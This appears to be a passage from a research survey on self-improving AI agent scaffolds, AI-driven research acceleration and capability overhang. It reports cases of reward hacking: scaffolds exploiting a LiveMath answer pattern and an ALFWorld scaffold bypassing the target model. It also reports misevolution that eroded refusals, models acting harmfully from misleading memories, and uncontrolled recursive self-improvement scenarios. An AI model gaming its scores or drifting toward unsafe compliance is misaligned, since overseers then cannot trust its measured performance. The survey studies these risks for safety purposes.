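A search that avoids luck and overfitting still has to work with the same model. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that this sets a limit. Let the quality of an agent's work run from 0 to 1, let $V_0$ be its starting value, and let $\eta_t$ be the gain in round $t$. If quality never falls, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V_0.$$

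An agent that starts at 0.4 out of 1 can gain at most 0.6, however many rounds it runs, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The argument for frozen models adds two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can let the agent achieve results it couldn't achieve before. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to check repairs that it previously couldn't check. The second is that the weights $W$ set a maximum quality $V^*(W)$ that no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

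These assumptions imply that the agent must level off at or below $V^*(W)$, and that only changing the model can raise this limit. An agent with a frozen model may still improve a great deal, and unevenly, before it levels off. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want safety audits to track changes to the scaffold as well as to the weights.

The mathematics is simple, as they acknowledge, and assuming a maximum exists comes close to assuming the conclusion. That assumption seems reasonable for a scaffold made of prompts and error handling, but less so for one that can call a stronger model or collect information for years. The argument also gives no way to calculate the maximum, which could be far above what agents achieve today. Any score that stops at 100 per cent must level off, even if someone keeps retraining the model, so a flat benchmark curve is weak evidence of a limit in the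 weights.

Kim and colleagues' results on phone and web tasks give some support to the assumption that scaffolds extend what a model can do, but their results on hard questions give little.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues studied agents revising their own work with an unchanged scaffold. On 55 software faults, Claude Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 over successive revisions. Part of this decline occurred because the loop stopped working on each fault once its tests passed, leaving fewer and harder faults for later revisions. The amount of code changed also tended to fall from one commit to the next in 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, but the same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by people working before AI tools. The researchers propose a more direct test but haven't run it. They would give the same model increasingly capable scaffolds,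 ending with one that lets it write and keep new tools, and count the tasks it solves at least once in many attempts.

SICA's results on reasoning tests show that an improvement loop can stall with an agent that scores below a model it can call. Robeyns and colleagues ran a separate search on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could pass problems to OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers. On its own, o3-mini scored 87 per cent on AIME and 79 per cent on GPQA. The agent averaged 76 per cent across the two tests, and it improved little over several rounds of adding checkers and mathematics tools.

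Often the agent handed the problem to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps sometimes interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning. An agent that only returned o3-mini's answers would have averaged about 83 per cent, so the search ended some way short of the best result possible with the models it had. The researchers suggest training models together with their scaffolds, but didn't test this.

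Adding agents doesn't necessarily raise the limit. Picking the best answer from several agents can do no better than the best of them. A majority vote could, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues pooled 30 runs of two models from the same company, and for 23 of the 55 faults, most runs failed. A better model is the surest remedy, but it requires the expensive training that scaffold search avoids.

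On some tasks, a better scaffold can still raise a frozen model's score substantially. Wang and colleagues let agents rewrite their scaffolds while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games, with a budget of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent when it could revise its play but not its scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2 per cent. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive screens. These games give frequent feedback and require skills that the starting scaffold didn't supply, whereas most of the terminal tasks need little more than a command line. However, the agents adapted their scaffolds to each game, so the results don't show that one scaffold would work for all of them.

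Frequent feedback matters because a search can't rank candidates that all score zero. Zhou lists poor feedback and a weak model as separate limits on his system, and either could explain its failure on NetHack.

### Scores without the intended improvement

A loop keeps whatever raises the score, even if the agent earns points without doing the intended work. This happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Ding and colleagues describe clear examples in other systems and count them as overfitting.

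In LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, 21 of the 35 questions used in the search had an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option making this claim was the right answer all 21 times. Three search methods found the pattern. One produced code to detect the option, another made it the default choice, and the third added an instruction for the model to select it without solving the problem.

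The held-out questions had the same pattern. With the new scaffold, a very small model correctly answered all 53 questions of this type, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of about 60 per cent would look like real progress in mathematics to anyone who didn't separate the two groups.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 was the improving agent for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. It wrote a 503-line scaffold with a table of where objects are usually found and fixed steps for cleaning, heating and cooling them. The scaffold won every game in the search without calling the target model, which it was supposed to help. It would be useful to someone who only wanted to win ALFWorld, but its score doesn't measure how well the target model can plan.

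Testing on held-out tasks can't reveal a shortcut that also works on those tasks. To find such shortcuts, Ding and colleagues have an agent look for suspicious code and prompts, disable them and test the scaffold again. A person checks which parts the agent proposes to disable, so each audit takes some human time as well as another evaluation. The audit may miss shortcuts that are intertwined with the rest of the scaffold.

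RRSI has a language model read code changes before any test and reject those that contain task names, answers or other material specific to the benchmark. In the coding search, it screened 38 candidates and rejected one outright, because the edit changed a component other than the one declared. That run provides little evidence about how well the check catches shortcuts. Some shortcuts are also hard to spot. In the legal search, Meta-Harness, which lacked this check, produced a 730-word work method that closely followed the grading scheme without naming any task.

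Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach also helps. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn that a system allowed to rewrite its own tests can game them, and Zhou's system keeps the scores and the division of tasks outside the agent's control. This takes little effort, but it wouldn't have prevented the LiveMath shortcut, which didn't change the test.

### Loss of safe behaviour

A loop that scores only finished tasks won't reject an edit for making an agent more willing to do harm. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful side effects of self-improvement, which they call misevolution. In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had learned. The researchers then sent it requests for harmful code, with and without these notes in the prompt.

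Without the notes, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of the attack requests and the other 0.6 per cent succeeded. With the notes, it refused 54.4 per cent, 20.6 per cent succeeded, and the remaining 25 per cent counted as neither. The model's weights were the same in both cases. The notes came from ordinary software repairs and may have shifted the model towards completing whatever it was asked to do.

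Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and the feedback they had received. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had earned good feedback before but harmed someone's interests now. In one case, a medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. The researchers designed the memories to be misleading, so the figure shows that models can be misled this way, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in practice.

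*SEABench* (2026) measured both task performance and safety in 720 tests. Agents that had improved themselves completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the original agents, but had significantly more safety failures. The benchmark targets situations where pressure to satisfy users leads to unsafe behaviour later, so its tests aren't typical of everyday use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing studies don't establish how often agents become less safe when nobody is attacking them. It recommends giving agents harmless tasks to learn from, repeating a fixed set of safety tests, and recording which edits the loop accepted and rejected.

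One tested remedy is to store examples of refusals in the agent's memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that this limited the success of attacks, but the agents also refused more harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks. Storing a mixture of refusals and completed tasks gave results in between.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating each scaffold edit like a change to safety-critical software, with fixed safety requirements, gradual release and a way to restore the old version. It presents these measures as subjects for future research. Safety tests would add to the computation needed for every candidate, and small tests would miss many safety problems. If an edit lowers an agent's refusal rate from 99 to 95 per cent, the agent will comply with at most one request in about 28 per cent of tests that use 50 harmful requests.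 A loop that compares each version only with the one before could accept a series of such losses. RRSI guards against this for task scores by comparing each candidate with the best score so far, and a loop could apply the same rule to refusals.

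## Whether scaffold gains can speed up AI progress

In the scaffold loop, people or agents keep improving the scaffold of a frozen model. If this makes agents better at AI research, it could speed up a second feedback loop, the research loop, in which agents help build a better model sooner and that model could run even better agents. If the scaffold loop only makes agents better at office work, it may do little for AI progress.

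### The scaffold loop and the research loop

Suppose the first round of the scaffold loop raises a score by $g$ points, and every later round adds a fraction $k$ of the gain before it. For $k$ below 1, the total gain is

$$g + gk + gk^2 + \cdots = \frac{g}{1-k}.$$

If $k$ is 0.8, a first gain of 10 points leads to a total gain of 50 points. If $k$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and only the ceiling set by the frozen model would stop the loop.

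SICA's last three record scores added 16, 9 and 6 points, so each gain was roughly 0.6 times the one before. If that ratio held, all later records together would add $6 \times 0.6/(1-0.6) = 9$ points. Three noisy numbers are a poor basis for a forecast, but they illustrate that a loop of this kind may have little left to gain by the time anyone can estimate $k$.

The research loop can raise the limit on what better scaffolds can achieve. Agents write training code, prepare data and run experiments to produce a new model that can use scaffolds the old one couldn't. People can then start a new scaffold search. Each turn of this loop costs far more than a scaffold search because it includes experiments and a training run. Whether the loop speeds up depends on whether agents improve at research faster than the problems get harder.

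### Returns to research effort

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. If a new method gets the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. According to the paper, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 made it possible to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text with about 700 times less training compute.

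The returns to research effort, $r$, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If $A$ is efficiency and $S$ is all the research done so far, then

$$A \propto S^r,$$

so doubling $A$ means multiplying $S$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the last one did.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that nothing else limits them. Twice the efficiency then gives twice as much research per month on the same chips, and the next doubling takes

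$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the last. With $r = 1.2$ that is 0.89 times as long, so progress speeds up. With $r = 0.8$ it is 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take a little over 6 years in the faster case and nearly 25 in the slower one. At $r = 1.2$ the formula also gives infinite efficiency after about nine years, which only means that it must stop being true before then.

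This is why fully automating AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, contrary to Good's argument from the 1960s. Cunningham and colleagues point to older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

Nobody knows $r$ well enough to say whether it is above or below 1. When growth is steady, $r$ equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to 3-fold a year for the first stage of training alone, and are 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole process. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply an $r$ from about 0.4 to 2.1. Outsiders also have only uncertain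 figures for the training compute of models since 2024, and none for the compute that companies use to run AI researchers.

### Partial automation and scarce chips

The formula assumes that AI does everything. Suppose instead that AI does 80 per cent of the work almost instantly, while people do the other 20 per cent at their old speed. Research then goes about five times as fast, and making the AI even faster adds almost nothing. The remaining 20 per cent might be deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call taste.

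Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that never went directly into a product. Full automation could quickly multiply the number of researchers without adding any chips.

A simple way to include this is to model research effort as $L^a E^{1-a}$, where $L$ is research labour, $E$ is experimental compute and $a$ is the weight on labour. If efficiency doubles, labour doubles but experimental compute doesn't, so research effort rises only by a factor of $2^a$. The next doubling then takes $2^{1/r - a}$ times as long as the last, and progress speeds up only if $r$ is greater than $1/a$. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If $a$ is one third, $r$ has to exceed 3, which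 is higher than any of the figures above.

That calculation may be too pessimistic. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. If doubling efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments, the condition would again be $r > 1$. That depends on whether small experiments predict what works in large models. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 study Cunningham and colleagues cite, argue that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, small experiments would miss some of the most valuable improvements.

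Eth and Davidson (2025), writing for the research group Forethought, and Whitfill and Wu (2025) proposed explicit formulas for how labour, AI and compute combine in AI research. Whitfill and Wu used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues are sceptical of all such formulas because a more capable model isn't equivalent to a larger number of human researchers. They prefer to measure directly how much research productivity rises when models improve.

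### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of model development where results are easy to check, and they name elicitation as one of them. Scaffold changes are easy to check because anyone can rerun the tests, while new model architectures are harder.

Uneven help of this kind tends to produce a spurt of progress. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them 50 times as efficient. The whole run becomes only 1.96 times as efficient, because the other process still uses as much compute as before. The feedback that drove the spurt then weakens, unless AI starts to improve the second process too. Natural limits can also end a spurt. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

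A spurt may also stay narrow. Models could become much better at optimising algorithms, and so speed up the research loop, without getting much better at work that is hard to score. AI research would then accelerate much more than the rest of the economy.

In a slower loop, better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth did.

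### How strong the research loop is

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to a product of three factors:

$$P = r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1,$$

where $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the response of research effort to AI capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. An acceleration counts as self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

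The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. On their rough calibration, each extra point on the index has to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent for $P$ to exceed 1. Judging by engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, so the loop would have about 60 per cent of the strength it needs. The researchers also see signs that the loop is getting stronger, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

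A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. If staff and chips keep growing and $P$ stays at 0.6, the feedback eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$. This is the same sum as in the scaffold loop, with $P$ in place of $k$. A speed-up at a company therefore doesn't by itself show that the speed-up would sustain itself.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

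The best outside measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, and that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

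Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. Zvi's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the list of what Anthropic shared. It includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and documents about research AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews.

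In the main measurement, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

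Unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered three internal models whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic's technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, a public model, gave a speed-up of 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when METR added the newer models.

Finding a cause was harder. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80 per cent, but called that figure very uncertain. If it is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without the added help from AI. METR thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

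METR learned from staff that AI speeds up research mostly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

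METR listed reasons why the figure of 1.9 could be too high or too low. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report two reasons why it could be too high. The speed-up might apply only to tasks that software or a language model can grade, or Anthropic's earlier results might have understated its progress at the time. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

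### What Anthropic had claimed

Anthropic's own figures vary widely because they measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware lists more figures from the company and notes that nobody had audited them.

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
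|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude writes | over 80% | People still direct and review the work |
| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Speed of training code after a model has optimised it | about 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | One task that is easy to score |
| Success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | 76%, up 50 points in six months | Anthropic's own test |
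| Productivity with the best internal model, in staff's own estimate | about 12 times | Quick, informal polls |
| Rate of progress on benchmarks since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Well-specified tasks only |

The polls and the benchmark result could be consistent. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. But the polls are not evidence that this happened. METR treated them as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as a company's rate of progress.

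Earlier surveys had the same problem. After Anthropic released its model Mythos, it reported that staff estimated a productivity gain of about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considered this very unlikely. METR (2026), in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, likewise concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

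In August, Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI speeds up research. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's public risk report described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had also become less confident in that judgement because models were starting to max out its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used numbers from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

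The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets consequences based on how much AI speeds up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, read the October evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

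Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and its position under the safety policy.

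### The case for doubt

It is possible to accept every measurement in METR's assessment and still doubt that AI research is taking off, because the estimate of acceleration depends a good deal on the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible explanation for the 1.4 figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were misleadingly low. Some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration would then reflect its scores catching up with its models' true ability, or its models catching up with those of its rivals.

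Someone who looked only at released models could also see a single large step instead of a faster trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in index score between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, two months apart, into nearly three doublings of METR's time horizon. One jump that large can steepen a fitted line for a whole year. Zvi disagreed with the single-step reading but thought it defensible until METR's data on internal models came out.

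The index scores also don't show that models improved equally at messy work. A company that trains heavily on automatically graded tasks should expect its scores to rise fastest on those tasks, where Cunningham and colleagues also predict narrow growth spurts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Finally, the 80 per cent share for AI is a judgement, since nobody could run Anthropic for a year without AI to test it.

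These objections weaken the claim that the acceleration is self-sustaining more than the claim that progress is faster. The unreleased models make a single lucky step a less plausible explanation, and METR checked the obvious rival explanation, training compute, against internal data. Zvi writes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic probably sped up, and AI probably contributed a good deal to that. However, the public calibration puts the loop below the point where it would keep accelerating without more staff and chips.

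Zvi extrapolates that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. The measured speed-up is far from enough to support this. The trend would also have to continue through the work that AI now does worst, without chips or experiments limiting progress. He acknowledges that bottlenecks may appear.

### The scaffold's share

None of these figures measures the effect of scaffolds alone. The 1.9 figure covers all progress on the index, and the 80 per cent covers every kind of AI help, from writing training code to analysing experiments. Anthropic's models, scaffolds and spending on agents all changed over the same period. If Anthropic tested its newer models with better scaffolds, that could also have affected the measurement directly.

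A cleaner test would give the same model the same research tasks under last year's scaffold and this year's. The experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues come closest, because their machine learning competitions resemble a small part of AI research. A coding environment helped a lot in those competitions, while search programs and teams of agents added little or nothing for strong models. This suggests that scaffolds gave research a large boost when coding agents first arrived, and smaller ones since. A scaffold that kept hundreds of agents working usefully on a shared project for weeks might add much more, but these experiments couldn't have shown that, because each competition lasted a day on one graphics processor.

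Even a real scaffold gain may be worth only a limited head start. Take a scaffold that improves research as much as one point on the Epoch index would, or about 9 per cent. With $r = 1$, efficiency ends up 9 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. If efficiency triples every year, that is a lead of

$$\frac{\ln 1.09}{\ln 3} \approx 0.08 \text{ years},$$

or about four weeks. Feedback at the estimated strength of 0.6 would stretch it to about ten weeks. A scaffold that doubled the productivity of research would be a different matter, with an eventual lead of about seven and a half months, or 19 with feedback.

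In both cases the lead builds up gradually and then stops growing, because a single improvement raises research productivity without raising its growth rate. For scaffolds to speed up progress year after year, new gains would have to keep coming. Successive gains on a frozen model tend to shrink, so most later gains would require new models, which depend on chips and training as well as on agents.

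## Capability overhang from better scaffolds

A better scaffold changes what a model can do as soon as someone installs it, though it speeds up AI research only gradually. If many models were in use and nobody had found the best scaffold for them, users and safety testers would underestimate them, and discovering that scaffold could make them all more capable within days.

### What writers mean by "overhang"

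The word "overhang" covers several gaps, which close in different ways. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by the research group AI Impacts, describes a gap between existing computers and the software to make use of them. If many suitable computers already exist when someone writes the first program for a very capable AI, their owners can run it on them, and many such systems appear at once.

Safety researchers also use the word "overhang" for ability that a model has but that its users haven't drawn out. For example, chain-of-thought prompting made existing large models better at arithmetic problems without retraining or new chips.

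OpenAI gave the term a more commercial meaning in January 2026, when its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) described capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) applied the term to the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. OpenAI's report *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures the gap by how much private reasoning ChatGPT does for different subscribers. Among people on the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile gets seven times as much reasoning as the median user.

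That figure is a poor measure of unused ability, since someone who wants a recipe doesn't need much reasoning. OpenAI itself calls it an imperfect proxy. The analyst Benedict Evans, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), thought talk of such a gap was a way for the company to avoid saying that its product doesn't clearly fit what people want. People close this gap one at a time, as they learn to use the tools, so it is unlikely to disappear suddenly.

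A scaffold overhang is the part of the gap that a better scaffold alone would release. For a frozen model $M$ on a given set of tasks, it is

$$O(M) = \max_{\Sigma} S(M, \Sigma) - S(M, \Sigma_0),$$

where $S$ is the score, $\Sigma_0$ is the best scaffold now in use, and the maximum runs over every scaffold that stays within some limit on cost per task. Without that limit, a scaffold that makes a thousand attempts at each task would count as a discovery. Nobody can calculate the maximum. A new scaffold that scores higher than the old one proves that the overhang was at least that large, but it says nothing about how much remains.

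### A gap that grows while scores stand still

Take an invented example with 100 tasks:

| | Score now | Best achievable score | Scaffold overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 35 | 60 | 25 |
| Its successor | 38 | 75 | 37 |

Measured scores rise by only 3 points between the two models, but the best achievable score rises by 15, so most of the improvement doesn't show in the scores and the overhang grows from 25 to 37 points. If somebody then discovers a scaffold that gets the most out of both models, the successor immediately gains 37 points without any work by its developer. The older model rises to 60, far above the successor's score the day before, and anyone who kept a copy of it gains that capability too.

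The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments include a real example of this. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench run and replaced its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the simple starting scaffold, the newer model had solved 19.0 per cent of the tasks, slightly less than the older model's 20.0. Its advantage appeared only with the best agent's evolved scaffold, where it solved 59.5 per cent, compared with 50.0 for the older model.

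However, the starting scaffold was crude, and much better ones already existed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 63.7 per cent on the same benchmark with its vendor's scaffold, so the evolved scaffold did not bring out any new ability. The case is good evidence that a crude test scaffold can hide progress between models, but it only weakly supports the claim that the models had a lot of undiscovered ability.

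### Three bottlenecks

Auto-Enhance, a 2024 benchmark proposal, argues for treating scaffold discoveries as a special risk. It divides the limits on an agent into three kinds. The first is the structure of its thought, such as how it plans, summarises its progress and criticises its own work. The second is its tools, and the third is the model itself, including its reasoning ability and the length of text it can take in.

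In the simplest version of this picture, the weakest part sets the performance of the whole:

$$\text{performance} = \min(\text{structure}, \text{tools}, \text{model}).$$

Suppose the structure is good enough for a score of 40, the tools for 60 and the model for 75. The agent scores 40, the lowest of the three. Better tools alone add nothing, so a researcher who tries them may conclude that the idea failed. A better structure raises the score to 60, and better tools then raise it to 75. Real agents are less strictly limited by their weakest part, since a strong model can work around a clumsy tool, but the formula explains how an overhang can exist even after people have tried many of the right ideas one at a time.

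The fellows thought that a jump in capability from better structure or tools would be more dangerous than one from a better model. Improving the model takes a large training run, which few organisations can afford and which governments could in principle monitor. Others can reproduce a new way of planning from a description, using far less compute, so it spreads faster and is harder to regulate.

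The fellows were most concerned about open-weight models. If someone made a discovery as useful for agents as chain of thought was for arithmetic, models that people had already downloaded might suddenly run competent agents. Companies and hobbyists who had given up on unreliable agents would become interested again, and many might start improving their own. The fellows saw this as one route to recursive self-improvement happening in many places at once, with nobody in control.

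The premise about cost is well supported. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000. That $22,000 paid for finding the scaffold, and copying the finished file costs nothing. Running the scaffold can be expensive if it makes many calls to the model, but Davidson and colleagues point out that one user's bill would still be tiny compared with the cost of a training run.

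The premise about regulation is only partly right. Every request to a closed model passes through its developer's computers, so the developer can refuse customers, look for misuse or change the model's safeguards. A developer can't do any of this with a copy of an open-weight model running on someone else's hardware. The claim that a discovery would spread quickly assumes that a scaffold found with one model also works on others.

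### Whether a scaffold works on other models

Several groups have tested this by searching for scaffolds with one model and then using the best one, unchanged, with another. Lee and colleagues did so with the mathematics scaffold from Meta-Harness, and *Harness²* reports a similar test on office-style work and coding. *MemoHarness* (2026) used terminal tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) moved a scaffold from one company's model to another's, and *AutoSaddler* (2026) moved several from a strong model to a weaker one. *VERSE* (2026) took ten coding scaffolds found with a small model and tried them on two large open-weight models.

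| Scaffold | Found with | Moved to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 10.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | four other models | 1.6 to 8.7 |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | six other models | 3.8 to 23.3 |
| *Harness²*, coding tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GLM-5 | 17.3 |
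| *Harness²*, coding tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.6 |
| *Harness²*, coding tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Meta-Harness, in the same test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Ten scaffolds in *VERSE* | a small model | Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2 | about 0 on average |

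Most of the gains are positive, but they range from almost nothing to 40 points, and the larger ones should be discounted somewhat. The 40.5-point gain is measured against that crude scaffold. The mathematics scaffold raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models, one of which had helped to select it. An ordinary keyword search through the same collection of solved problems gained 3.4 points. The held-out set in *MemoHarness* has only 18 tasks, so one task is worth 5.6 points, which is more than the smallest gain.

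Researchers also tend to report favourable results for their own methods. *AutoSaddler* found that Meta-Harness added 0.2 points to Haiku's score, with a standard deviation of 2.7 over three runs, while its own scaffold added 5.6 points. A rival group ran this test and may have set up Meta-Harness less carefully than its own scaffold, but the gap is a reason to be careful with every number that lacks an outside check.

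*VERSE* suggests why the results differ so much. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in shell commands, still helped after the move to another model, while fixes for one model's habits didn't. In *HarnessCompass*, Sonnet's score rose by 3.4 points even on tasks that the search had never used, so the scaffold probably contained some generally useful engineering, like the first kind of fix.

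GLM-5, whose weights anyone can download, improved more than any other model in both the *MemoHarness* and *Harness²* coding tests, by 23.3 and 17.3 points. Two tests of one model don't establish a pattern, and the two large open-weight models in *VERSE* gained almost nothing. Still, the fellows worried about a scaffold developed on a closed model producing a large gain in an open one, and that has already happened on ordinary work tasks.

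A scaffold that fails on another model offers only limited protection, because people can repeat the search for that model. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes searches that adapted scaffolds to small models for about $20 per type of job. Scores rose significantly in 16 of 21 combinations of job and model, and the adapted small models recovered 89 per cent of a large model's performance at 4 per cent of its running cost. The fixes didn't transfer cleanly between models. Ministral-3-8B, for instance, needed new tools because it kept failing to edit files. But the search procedure worked on one model after another, so the search method could spread instead of any particular scaffold, with each user applying it to make their own.

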